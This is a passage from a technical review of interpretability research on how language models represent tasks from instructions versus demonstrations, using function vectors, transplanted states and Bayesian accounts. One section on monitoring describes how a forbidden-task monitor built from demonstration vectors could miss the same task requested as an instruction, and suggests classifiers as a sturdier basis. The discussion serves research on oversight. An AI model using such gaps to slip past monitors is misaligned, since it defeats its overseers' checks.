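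Some of this match comes from how the heads were chosen. The demonstration heads were chosen because they best repaired shuffled prompts. The instruction heads were chosen using prompts made of filler and a query, which are closer to a bare query than to ten wrong demonstrations.

The instruction vector also has to overcome the wrong demonstrations. After ten misleading pairs such as "Japan: Santiago; Chile: Paris", the state at the last token already reflects those pairs. Instruction heads have much smaller causal effects than demonstration heads, so the sum of their outputs may specify the right task but be too weak to change the answer. Multiplying the instruction vector by a few different factors would show whether strength is the problem.

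A fairer test would choose both sets of heads on one kind of uninformative prompt and then compare both vectors on bare queries. Until such a test is run, the mismatched results are good evidence that function vectors depend on the setting, but weaker evidence that the model has two representations of the task.

### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

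| | Luo and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they transfer | The whole state at the last colon | The summed outputs of 20 heads |
| How they insert it | It replaces the existing state | They add it to the existing state |
| Where they insert it | Best layer on validation data, halfway up or higher | A third of the way up |
| Prompt that receives it | The same pictures for both vectors | Bare queries or shuffled demonstrations |
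| Tasks | 6 | 50 |
| Instructions per task | 1 | The 5 most accurate |

The choice between the whole state and 20 heads probably matters most. A sum of 20 heads omits what many weaker heads contribute to the whole state, and it loses more when the information is spread across many heads, as it seems to be for instructions. It also omits most of the heads that Yang and colleagues found common to both kinds of prompt, since those heads barely overlap with the function-vector heads. The words "city" and "cities" in Idefics2's vectors suggest that the whole state contains the kind of output these shared heads produce. Davidson and colleagues note that they did not test whole-state task vectors and that their results can't rule out a common representation.

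Replacing the state rather than adding to it also makes success easier when the prompt contains a conflicting task, because replacement erases whatever the prompt left at that position. Luo and colleagues tested a few such cases by asking a model one question about an image and transplanting the vector of an instruction to answer another. The model often performed the transplanted task, but tended not to when that task was unusual, such as recognizing car logos, and the prompt asked for something common in training, such as reading text. These are individual examples without accuracy figures, so they show that replacement can fail but not how often.

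Adding a vector doesn't necessarily make it dependent on format, though. Nadaf, who adds differences between whole states, compared transfer between prompt templates of the same style with transfer between styles, such as natural and symbolic. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the six models. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2, the averages were 72% within a style and 74% across styles. This doesn't prove that style has no effect, but the average across styles was equal or slightly higher in all six models, so there is no sign that changing style hurts transfer. Nadaf takes his vectors from demonstrations, so this is evidence about layout, not instructions. It still suggests that the format dependence of Davidson and colleagues' vectors comes more from how they select heads than from addition.

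The choice of tasks may also have contributed. All six of Luo and colleagues' tasks require one fact about a thing, and a state that conveys little more than "city" or "colour" might be enough to produce the answer. Many of the 50 tasks in the other study require an operation on a list, such as picking the word that comes first alphabetically. The model could represent the category of the answer the same way after an instruction as after a set of demonstrations, but represent the operation differently.

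The two results are therefore compatible. An instruction and some examples can each produce a state sufficient for the same simple task, while the vectors built from the 20 most influential heads under each prompt work best in different contexts. Transplanting whole states on all 50 tasks, in the models Davidson and colleagues used, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of vector.

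### When the task is there to be copied

Both studies copy from the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a usable task vector exists anywhere else. They worked with base versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, repeated the main experiments on three Qwen3 models, and wrote every prompt in this layout:

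> Q: Germany
> A: Berlin

Five tokens appear in every example: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the colon after that. Li and colleagues searched for the best layer for each token, then copied the token's state at that layer and transplanted it onto the same token of a bare query.

Across 14 simple tasks, only vectors taken from the second colon, just before the answer, worked reliably. For most tasks, vectors from the other four positions gave accuracies near zero. The few partial successes were mostly on tasks where the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the query, such as giving the first item of a list. Adding examples to the prompt improved the vectors at the second colon, but the vector was absent again at the next "Q", so the model apparently assembles it each time it is about to answer.

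Information about which task is under way, by contrast, persists across tokens. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the 14 tasks apart from the state at a single token, and the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate at nearly every token after the first complete example. Some tasks can be recognized by their vocabulary, but accuracy stayed high among nine list tasks that use the same words. A classifier can therefore recognize the task from a state that has no effect when transplanted.

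Copying from one position also misses parts of some tasks:

- On two tasks that require counting, such as how many of three words are colours, the vector recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy in all three Gemma models, even with 32 examples.
- When the answer has several parts that follow different rules, the vector covers only the first part. In one task, "opponent, iDisk" should give "ally, Apple", an antonym and then a manufacturer. The transplant produced the antonym but not the manufacturer.

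For tasks with several parts, the information about the next part appears at the comma before it. Li and colleagues copied the state at that comma and transplanted it onto the comma in a new answer. The next word was correct 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. When they transplanted the state from the colon instead, it was correct less than 1% of the time.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that replacing the state at one position never transferred the task in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, although a classifier could identify the task from the states with 100% accuracy. Replacing the states at several positions at once, about 30% of the way up the network, transferred it 96% of the time. The paper suggests that earlier methods succeeded because they averaged over many prompts, which would capture information spread over several positions.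 Averaging can't explain why the original task vectors worked, because Hendel and colleagues copied one state from one prompt and recovered most of the model's accuracy. The difference may be partly due to depth. Single-position transplants tend to work best near the middle of the network, and 30% of the way up, the information may not yet have reached the last token.

Both experiments on position use demonstrations, so their findings may not hold for instructions. The last colon is a good place to copy from when each example has also had a colon followed by an answer, but an instruction offers no such series. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* also attributes the transfer to templates that the model stores at the outputs of the examples, and an instruction without examples has no such outputs. If a copy from the last colon misses information that is still at the words of the instruction,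 an instruction vector could be weaker than a demonstration vector even though both prompts eventually lead to the same state. Repeating the search over positions with instruction prompts would test this.

### Monitoring a model for a task

Davidson and colleagues conclude from the mismatched evaluations that if a task's representation depends on how a prompt presents the task, it will be hard to identify, monitor or amplify in realistic prompts. They mention prompts that mix several kinds of demonstration, role prompts, explanations, and tasks that a user has disguised.

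For example, a developer who wants to detect when a model performs a forbidden task might compute a function vector from demonstrations of the task and raise an alarm when the model's state is similar enough to that vector. If a user requests the task with an instruction instead, the model could perform it while its state is too different from the vector to set off the alarm.

Davidson and colleagues' evidence for the risk is indirect, since they did not build such a monitor. They tested whether adding a vector makes a model perform a task, while a monitor only has to recognize the task. Li and colleagues' classifiers show that recognition can be much easier. They trained the classifiers on tokens whose vectors don't work when transplanted, then tested them on the colon, whose vector does. The classifiers identified every task correctly except some of the list operations, where accuracy was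 about 75%. They also recognized some of the two-part tasks for which transplanting the state made the model perform only the first part.

A trained classifier therefore looks like a better basis for a monitor than a function vector. But Li and colleagues used only demonstration prompts, so their results don't show whether a classifier trained on demonstrations would recognize the same task in an instruction. A developer could test this by training the classifier on one kind of prompt and counting how many cases of the other kind it misses.

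## Whether instructions and demonstrations strengthen each other

Many prompts combine a short instruction with a few demonstrations. If both produce the same internal task representation, using them together can only strengthen it. If the representations differ, each may also supply something the other lacks. Two of the studies that compared instructions with demonstrations also combined them, by taking a vector from each kind of prompt and inserting both into the model together.

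### Adding both function vectors

Davidson and colleagues added the demonstration function vector and the instruction function vector to the residual stream after the same layer, about a third of the way up the network. In three of their four main models, adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for which this layer is a poor choice. The researchers had extracted the two vectors independently and were surprised that they didn't interfere with each other. When they tried different pairs of layers, the same three models did best with both vectors added after the same layer.

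They take the gain as evidence that the two vectors carry different information. But the second vector also makes the intervention larger, and it brings in more heads. In the 3B models, where the two lists of 20 heads share 7, the combined vector draws on 33 different heads and counts the shared ones twice:

$$v_D + v_I = \sum_{\text{demonstrations only}} \bar{a}^D + \sum_{\text{instructions only}} \bar{a}^I + \sum_{\text{shared}} \left(\bar{a}^D + \bar{a}^I\right)$$

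A vector built from the 33 strongest demonstration heads would show how much of the gain comes from the number of heads.

Davidson and colleagues controlled for size by adding the same function vector twice. For some models and prompts, this worked about as well as adding the instruction and demonstration vectors together, and occasionally better. They conclude that some of the benefit of adding both comes from amplification, but leave open how much.

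Doubling matched the combination less often when they tested each vector in the other's setting, such as a demonstration vector on a bare query. They took this as a sign that the combination helps in both settings. However, the combination has an advantage in these tests because it always includes the vector that suits the setting, while the doubled vector is the unsuitable one. Doubling also did less well when they inserted the vectors at their best layers, perhaps because a single vector is too weak at the fixed layer and doubling partly makes up for that.

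### Information or strength

Neither comparison holds the strength of the intervention constant. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, their sum has length $\sqrt{2 + 2c}$. This is about 1.41 for perpendicular vectors, whereas a doubled vector has length 2. If the sum beats a single vector, its greater length could be the reason. If the sum only ties with a doubled vector, it could still contain extra information that made up for its shorter length. Even if the sum beats the doubled vector, the reason might be that the doubled vector is too strong.

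A fairer test would control the length separately from the mixture. After scaling both vectors to length 1, one could insert

$$v(w, s) = s\,\frac{w\,v_D + (1-w)\,v_I}{\lVert w\,v_D + (1-w)\,v_I \rVert}$$

where $w$ sets the proportion of the demonstration vector and $s$ sets the total length. For each proportion, the researcher would find the best length on one set of queries and measure accuracy on another. If an even mixture still beat both pure vectors, strength could not explain it.

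It could still win without combining two kinds of task information. Suppose both vectors contain the same task direction $\mathbf{r}$, but each also has a part that reflects the style of the prompt, and these parts happen to be opposite:

$$v_D = \frac{\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v_I = \frac{\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{n}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the instruction and demonstration vectors are also perpendicular, although they carry identical task information. Their sum is $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{r}$, and the doubled demonstration vector is $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{r} + \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{n}$. If later layers ignore $\mathbf{n}$, the sum and the doubled vector have exactly the same effect, so a single shared code would produce a tie. If $\mathbf{n}$ disturbs later layers, the sum works better because $\mathbf{n}$ cancels out.

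A useful control would mix two demonstration vectors from different prompt layouts. If mixing them helped as much as mixing an instruction vector with a demonstration vector, we could explain the gain without assuming that instructions contribute something special.

### Averaging instead of adding

Luo and colleagues averaged the instruction vector and the example vector instead of adding them. In Idefics2, transplanting the average onto pictures worked 18% better than transplanting the vector from five text examples (probably 18 percentage points, since the paper uses "%" that way elsewhere). The instruction vector alone had only matched the example vector. Accuracy also varied less from run to run with the average.

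This result is harder to attribute to the vector's length, because an average is never longer than the longer of the two vectors being averaged. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71.

The lower variance is less informative. Each task had only one instruction, so the instruction vector was the same in every run, while the example vector varied with the examples drawn. Averaging the example vector with any constant vector halves its random variation, even if the constant adds no information about the task.

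The higher accuracy could also come from averaging itself. One prompt with five examples gives a noisy estimate of the task, and averaging it with almost any second estimate might improve it. Comparing against an average of two example vectors from different sets of five examples would test this. Luo and colleagues varied the number of examples and conclude that including the instruction vector reduces how many are needed. That is useful in practice even if the instruction helps only as much as a few more examples would.

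Both experiments take the two vectors from separate prompts. When one prompt contains both an instruction and demonstrations, the model can use the instruction to interpret the demonstrations, and the resulting vector may not be the sum or average of the separate ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why prompts with both often work better, but note that the results support this only in a controlled setting.

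### Two pieces of evidence about one task

A common theory of in-context learning explains why the two prompts should help each other without assuming that they do different jobs. It treats the task as hidden and everything in the prompt as evidence about it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, set out a version in which the instruction and the demonstrations have separate terms. Leaving aside the query, the odds of task $t$ against a rival $t'$, given an instruction $i$ and $N$ demonstrations, are

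$$\frac{P(t \mid \text{prompt})}{P(t' \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{P(t)}{P(t')} \times \frac{p(i \mid t)}{p(i \mid t')} \times \prod_{n=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_n, y_n \mid t)}{p(x_n, y_n \mid t')}$$

The first ratio is the prior odds, before the model has read the instruction or the demonstrations. Each of the other ratios measures how much more likely a piece of the prompt is under one task than under the other.

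Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that the task is to name capitals start at 1 to 9. The instruction is 20 times as likely to appear if this is the task as if it is not, and each of two demonstrations is 3 times as likely.

| Evidence | Odds for capitals | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Instruction | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Two demonstrations | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Both | 180 to 9 | 95% |
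| Instruction, counted twice | 400 to 9 | 98% |

Each prompt alone leaves considerable doubt, and together they remove most of it. The last row assumes that doubling a vector counts its evidence twice. The probability is then even higher than with both prompts, although the model has received no new information. On this account, it would not be surprising for a doubled vector to match the combination.

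Multiplying the factors is correct only if the instruction and the demonstrations are all independent of one another once the task is fixed. If the second demonstration is a copy of the first, its factor should be 1, and the demonstrations bring the probability to only 25%. The instruction can also depend on the demonstrations, or they on it. In Davidson and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the instructions after seeing solved cases. If an unrepresentative set of cases had led it to write a misleading instruction, the two prompts would have shared a mistake, and their agreement would have been weaker evidence than the formula implies.

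Repeating Davidson and colleagues' control with ambiguous demonstrations would test more directly whether the instruction vector adds information or only strength. For example, Tong and colleagues give the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris, which fit "name the capital" and "name the largest city" equally well. The factor between the two tasks is therefore 1, and counting the pairs twice leaves it at 1. But for the United States, the capital is Washington and the largest city is New York. An instruction that mentions capitals would settle which task is meant, while doubling the demonstration vector should not.

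### One internal code or two

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In the worked example, the prior contributes −2.2, the instruction 3.0 and the two demonstrations 1.1 each, for a total of 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 95%.

A network could compute this total in at least two ways. It could use one internal code, with both prompts moving the state along a single "capitals" direction, the instruction by 3.0 and the demonstrations by 2.2. Or it could use two codes, with the instruction moving the state by 3.0 along one direction, the demonstrations moving it by 2.2 along another, and later layers adding the two amounts. The answers would be the same, so we can't tell how many codes the network uses from evidence that adds up perfectly at the output.

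Researchers could test whether a model uses the same representation for instructions and demonstrations by removing the direction that carries the instruction's contribution. If the representation is shared, the model would also lose the benefit of the demonstrations, but it would keep that benefit if the representations were separate.

### Repeated and reworded instructions

An instruction contributes one factor and each demonstration contributes another, so the instruction is equivalent to a fixed number of demonstrations. With the numbers above, it is worth $\ln 20 / \ln 3 \approx 2.7$ demonstrations. The instruction changes the probability little once there are many demonstrations, which fits Luo and colleagues' description of it as a way to reduce the number of examples needed.

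Tong and colleagues prove a bound with this structure. Under their assumptions, the gap between a model's prediction and the prediction of someone who knows the task is eventually at most

$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon$$

The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well a typical demonstration distinguishes the right task from its closest alternative. A single instruction affects only $\beta$, which doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations $N$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one, and more demonstrations don't necessarily reduce it.

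Repeating the instruction before every demonstration doesn't change the bound, because the copies aren't independent evidence. Independently chosen paraphrases can each contribute a new factor, as new demonstrations do. But rewording one's own instruction probably adds much less evidence, since all the versions may contain the same misunderstanding.

The theory also covers instructions that were never paired with the intended task in training. One example is "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English but mostly means "undo" in programming. Bayes' rule, applied strictly, would give the intended task a probability of zero however many demonstrations followed. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model extends its scores smoothly from familiar to unfamiliar instructions. A misleading instruction then imposes a fixed penalty on the intended task, which demonstrations can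 overcome. If each demonstration has its own misleading label, the penalties can accumulate as quickly as the evidence.

They illustrated this by giving Qwen3-235B-A22B between 1 and 50 solved additions, some with the wrong operator sign. When every demonstration used "×" but gave the sum, the probabilities of the correct digits changed a lot with each new demonstration at first, then stabilized. When the sign varied at random between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities kept changing sharply even after many demonstrations. The experiment uses a single query and measures how much the probabilities change, not how often the model is right. It supports the contrast between consistent and inconsistent instructions, but it doesn't show that the model computes anything like the formula.

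### How demonstrations add up inside the network

The Bayesian account describes behaviour. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* looks for a similar sum in the function vector, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. To isolate the contribution of demonstration $i$, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query, and computed a function vector $v_i$. They then fitted the vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

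$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

The sum closely matched the original vector, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.925. The researchers also report that the match was better than chance, which matters because a high cosine alone could mean little. More importantly, inserting the summed vector into bare queries reproduced most of the original's effect.

Some demonstrations count more than others. "Put: put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word", so in the Bayesian account it should barely shift the odds between them. The researchers built prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous like this. In one past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of their attention to demonstrations. When the researchers blocked attention between demonstrations, the share fell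 to 32%, close to the 30% expected if attention were spread evenly. The model apparently compares the demonstrations with one another to find the informative ones.

Informative demonstrations also improve answers. In an experiment by Tong and colleagues, models had to name a sport for each country. Two Qwen3 models scored 16% and 20% with eight demonstrations that could fit several rules, and 56% and 60% with eight that pointed to distinctive national sports.

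The paper suggests that this linear combination might also explain why Davidson and colleagues' two vectors work together, but its prompts contain no instructions. To test this with the same method, one could put an instruction before the demonstrations, extract a vector while the last token can attend only to the instruction and the query, and check whether that vector fits into the sum as another term. A real prompt might not behave like Davidson and colleagues' addition, though. Each head's attention weights total 1, so any weight on the instruction leaves less for the rest of the prompt.

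### Belief as a position between task vectors

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the probabilities themselves in a network's states. They trained small transformers on artificial data, such as sequences of rolls from one of three biased dice. To predict the next roll well, the model has to work out which die it is seeing. In the middle layers, its state was approximately

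$$\mathbf{h} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_k \beta_k\, \boldsymbol{\theta}_k + \boldsymbol{\nu}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average state, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$ is the task vector of die $k$ and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ reflects the latest roll. The weights $\beta_k$ add up to 1, and they closely followed the exact Bayesian probabilities of the three dice. With three tasks, the possible mixtures form a triangle. The state starts near the middle and moves toward one corner as evidence accumulates. When the researchers changed the weights, the model's predictions moved toward those for the new mixture.

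There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in a full-sized language model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) used a model's behaviour to track its belief about which persona it was speaking as while the prompt supplied more evidence. Yan and colleagues used the same kind of prompt, a list of statements by one persona, but measured the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The weight on the correct persona, out of three, rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The exact probabilities are unknown here, so the result shows that the weight grows with evidence but not that it equals a Bayesian probability.

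If states work this way, averaging two of them does not combine their evidence. In the capitals example, the instruction's state would have a weight of 0.69 on capitals and the demonstrations' state a weight of 0.50. Their average would have a weight of about 0.60, less than the instruction alone and far below the 0.95 that a model should reach after reading both. Yet Luo and colleagues' average outperformed each vector alone, so the gain must have another source. Averaging may cancel noise, each vector may be strong on tasks where the other is weak, or the two may supply different parts of the information needed to answer.

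Yan and colleagues also found that the Bayesian picture applies only to tasks the model has already learned. Models trained on a large variety of tasks could also handle new ones, using a set of directions nearly perpendicular to those for the main training tasks. In the dice experiment, when the directions for the main training tasks were removed, the model lost more than its entire gain from context on those tasks, but only 12% of its gain on new ones. When the other set was removed, it lost 4% of its gain on the main tasks and 96% on new ones.

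In 12 pretrained language models, demonstrations of ordinary word tasks moved the model's internal state toward the matching task vector, while demonstrations of the same tasks with an unnatural twist left it nearly perpendicular to all the task vectors. Unrelated directions in such large spaces are usually close to perpendicular anyway. This part of the study involved no interventions. The experiments also didn't include instructions, so they don't show whether describing an unfamiliar task would move the state in the same directions as demonstrating it.

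### What each prompt supplies

Luo and colleagues suggest that their average works because the instruction gives a general definition of the task that doesn't depend on the choice of examples, while the examples show the format of the answer. For instance, Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", and only an instruction rules out the second. The instruction "Name the capital", in turn, doesn't determine whether to answer "Cairo" or "The capital of Egypt is Cairo". However, Luo and colleagues' scoring ignored capitalization, so if format explains their gain, it must be through other aspects of format.

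Research on demonstrations similarly distinguishes task recognition, which is identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", from task learning, which is working out which inputs go with which answer. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) scores attention heads on each. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in the space spanned by the output vectors of the possible answers. Its learning score is its average preference for the correct answer over the wrong ones, divided by its recognition score.

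Suppose the two possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and their output vectors are perpendicular with length 1. A head that adds 3 to both scores has a recognition score of $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ and a learning score of 0, because it makes both words more likely without favoring either. A head that adds 1 to the correct answer's score and subtracts 1 from the other's has a recognition score of 1.4, but its learning score is $2/1.4 \approx 1.4$, the highest possible.

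In Llama3-8B, the two scores mostly identified different heads when averaged over the classification datasets. The recognition heads overlapped considerably with induction heads, which makes sense because copying earlier labels is an easy way to identify the possible labels. The learning heads attended more to the query. Yang, Cho and Inoue also report that disabling each group mainly affected the corresponding component, so a model can identify the possible answers without identifying the right one.

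All their prompts contain demonstrations, so the connection to instructions is an inference. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification tasks because short instructions often don't name the labels, which fits this inference. But the division between what instructions and demonstrations convey isn't strict. An instruction can list the labels, "Name the capital" already restricts the answers to cities, and enough varied demonstrations can define a task precisely.

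If an answer needs both the right mapping and the right format, the worked example changes. Suppose the instruction leaves the probability of the right format at 50% and two demonstrations raise it to 90%. Treating mapping and format as independent gives these probabilities of a correct answer:

| Evidence | Right mapping | Right format | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | 69% | 50% | 34% |
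| Two demonstrations | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Instruction, counted twice | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| Demonstrations, counted twice | 90% | 99% | 89% |

In this case, counting the instruction twice can't raise the probability of a correct answer above 50%, however certain the mapping becomes, because the instruction contains no information about format. Counting the demonstrations twice works even better than using both prompts, because the demonstrations contain some evidence about both the mapping and the format. A doubled demonstration vector could therefore match the combination even if the instruction and the demonstrations supplied different things, so the doubled instruction vector is the more informative comparison. It should fall furthest behind the combination on bare queries. The gap should be smaller on prompts with shuffled demonstrations, which already show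 the model what an answer looks like.

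## What training adds: base models against post-trained models

Davidson and colleagues think that training to predict text already gives base models the ability to learn from demonstrations, and that post-training adds a separate mechanism for instructions. They infer this from comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

### What changes in the heads

Instruction function vectors raise accuracy much more in post-trained models than in base models. The instruction-only heads are several layers deeper than the demonstration heads in base models, but at almost the same depth in post-trained ones. The number of shared heads and the similarity of their outputs don't change. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training leaves the demonstration heads unchanged and adds another mechanism alongside them.

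An equal number of shared heads doesn't necessarily mean the same heads, though, and the demonstration heads do change in at least one model. In Llama-3.2-3B, post-training roughly doubles the average causal effect of both the top 20 demonstration heads and the top 20 instruction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the instruction heads gain much. In OLMo-2 7B, the demonstration heads' average effect is 2.1 times that of the instruction heads in the base model and 2.7 times in the final one. Across these models, post-training doesn't consistently strengthen instructions while leaving demonstrations unchanged.

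### Base models already follow these instructions

The accuracies without any intervention are a more direct test of whether base models lack the ability. These are averages over the 50 tasks, before and after post-training:

| Model | With instructions | With ten demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 55% → 66% | 66% → 69% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 71% → 83% | 75% → 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 77% → 85% | 82% → 85% |
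| Llama-2 7B | 58% → 77% | 74% → 80% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 82% → 84% | 73% → 77% |

In the Llama models, post-training helps more with instructions than with demonstrations, as Davidson and colleagues would expect. OLMo-2 is the exception, since its base version does better with an instruction than with ten demonstrations, and post-training adds only about one point to its accuracy with instructions. Yet the base version's instruction function vectors are clearly weaker than those of the post-trained versions. A model can therefore follow instructions even if its function vector is weak. The weakness means that the summed outputs of 20 heads, added at one layer, capture less of whatever the model uses to follow instructions.

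The table may make the base models look better than they are, because Davidson and colleagues chose the five best wordings for each model and task from a large set. Post-training could make a model much better at following the other wordings without raising these averages. But the function vectors come from the same five wordings, and only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so a failure to follow the instructions can't explain why the base models' vectors are weak.

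Part of the weakness comes from the choice of layer. The experiment adds both vectors after layer 11, but in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the demonstration vector works best after layer 8 and the instruction vector after layer 15. In the post-trained version, both work best after layer 14. The deeper instruction heads in base models don't always come with a later best layer for the instruction vector. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B also has these deeper heads, but its instruction vector works best after layer 9, earlier than its demonstration vector. Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison at the best layer for each model and found the same overall pattern, so the choice of layer isn't the whole explanation.

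The claim that demonstrations are "more basic" could also mean that models learn to use them earlier in pretraining than instructions. Testing this would require trying both kinds of prompt on checkpoints saved during pretraining, because results from a finished base model can't show which kind it learned to use first.

### Which stage of post-training matters

The developers of OLMo-2 7B released a checkpoint after each stage of training, so Davidson and colleagues could follow the instruction vector through post-training. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Direct preference optimization then trains it to favor the better of two candidate answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for good answers.

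The instruction vector improved after fine-tuning and again after preference optimization, but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. The same two improvements appeared when the best layer was chosen for each checkpoint. Demonstration vectors worked in all four checkpoints.

Accuracy with ordinary instructions was 82%, 84%, 83% and 84% at the four checkpoints, with a standard error of about 2 points. So the vector improved twice, while the ability it is supposed to represent barely changed. Perhaps post-training concentrates the task information in fewer heads, or makes those heads' outputs stronger. The experiment can't separate the effect of preference optimization from that of additional training, because preference optimization always came second.

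*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base and post-trained models on a different kind of task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In the two models with a checkpoint for each training stage, the main change in answers also came during supervised fine-tuning.

### Giving a base model the post-trained model's vector

Post-training could make instruction vectors work better by changing the heads that produce them, the layers that respond to them, or both. To separate these possibilities, Davidson and colleagues added each post-trained model's instruction vectors to the corresponding base model.

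The vectors substantially improved the accuracy of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2 7B and OLMo-2 7B on bare queries, bringing it close to what the same vectors achieve in the post-trained models. The gains were even larger on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. In the two Llama-3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

In three of the five models, the layers that respond to the vector seem to be in place before post-training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the borrowed vector works after layer 11, where the base model's own instruction vector does badly. An instruction vector can therefore work at that layer, and the base model's own vector is either too weak there or in the wrong form.

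The post-trained model's heads have more than twice the causal effect on instructions, so their summed output may simply be a longer vector. An easy check would be to scale the base model's vector to the same length and see how much of the post-trained vector's advantage remains. It would also help to insert a base model's vector into the post-trained model. If it worked well there, the main change would be in how the later layers respond.

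The failure in the Llama-3.2 models has no established explanation. Davidson and colleagues note that these models are distilled, meaning they learned partly from larger models' outputs. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B also already has an effective instruction vector, so adding one from another model could improve its performance less.

Stolfo and colleagues reported steering across models in a 2024 study of instruction following, and Lee and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a way to move steering vectors between different models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that combining the two ideas might give a model some benefits of post-training without the training. Their own experiment is a much easier case, because a post-trained model starts from its base model's weights.

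### Amplifying heads that already exist

A mechanism that looks new after post-training could also consist of heads that the base model already had and post-training only strengthened. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports such a case, although it concerns agreement with a user's stated opinion and so isn't evidence about instructions. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with its post-trained version head by head and found that post-training amplified the heads that carry the user's opinion and left the heads that retrieve answers essentially unchanged.

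Wu and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after instruction tuning. According to the summary in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), they found that tuning adjusts attention heads to capture relationships relevant to instructions, and rotates the representations in each layer's feed-forward block toward the tasks that users ask for. This suggests that the instruction heads should respond strongly to the words that convey the instruction, such as "translate" or "opposite". Davidson and colleagues mention this prediction but leave it to future work.

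The published experiments may also miss some of what post-training adds. Laubrock cites work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that much of it is concentrated at the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Davidson and colleagues' prompt template contains only the instruction, a line for the query and a line for the answer, with none of these tokens.

### The state at the end of the instruction

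Davidson and colleagues take their vectors from the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has read both the instruction and the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) look instead at the last token of the instruction, such as the full stop in "Given an adjective, state its antonym." The query comes afterwards, so any task information at the full stop must have formed without it.

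They used the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo-2, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and after direct preference optimization (DPO). Four of their eight tasks form two pairs, and the tasks in each pair share the same queries. In one pair, the model receives an adjective and gives either its antonym or its comparative. In the other, it receives an animal and either gives its typical colour or says whether it can fly. The remaining four tasks come from the benchmark BIG-bench and include counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

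For each prompt, Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the end of the instruction. They then gave the same model a filler token followed by the query, and replaced the filler's state with the recorded one. They did this at one layer, or at two or three layers at once, and measured two things. One was the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. The other was its logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. These are the largest average changes from patching one or two layers in the 7B models:

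| Task | Rank: base | Rank: SFT | Rank: DPO | Logit: base | Logit: SFT | Logit: DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −2.3 | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| Comparative | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −3.0 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Colour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Can it fly? | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.7 | +4.1 | +5.4 |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the recorded states instruction vectors and conclude that the model builds a compact representation of the task as soon as it has read the instruction. But the gains in rank are modest. Moving the correct answer from far down the list to first place on one prompt in eight would produce a gain of about 0.13. On two of the BIG-bench tasks, the 7B models gained at most 0.01. The end of the instruction therefore carries some usable task information, but the experiment doesn't show that it carries everything the model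 needs.

This matters for the comparison with demonstrations because Li and colleagues found a usable task vector only at the token just before the answer. Instructions might instead form one early. But Li and colleagues counted correct answers, and a gain of 0.1 in reciprocal rank can come with very few correct answers. Using the same measure on both kinds of prompt would show whether the timing differs.

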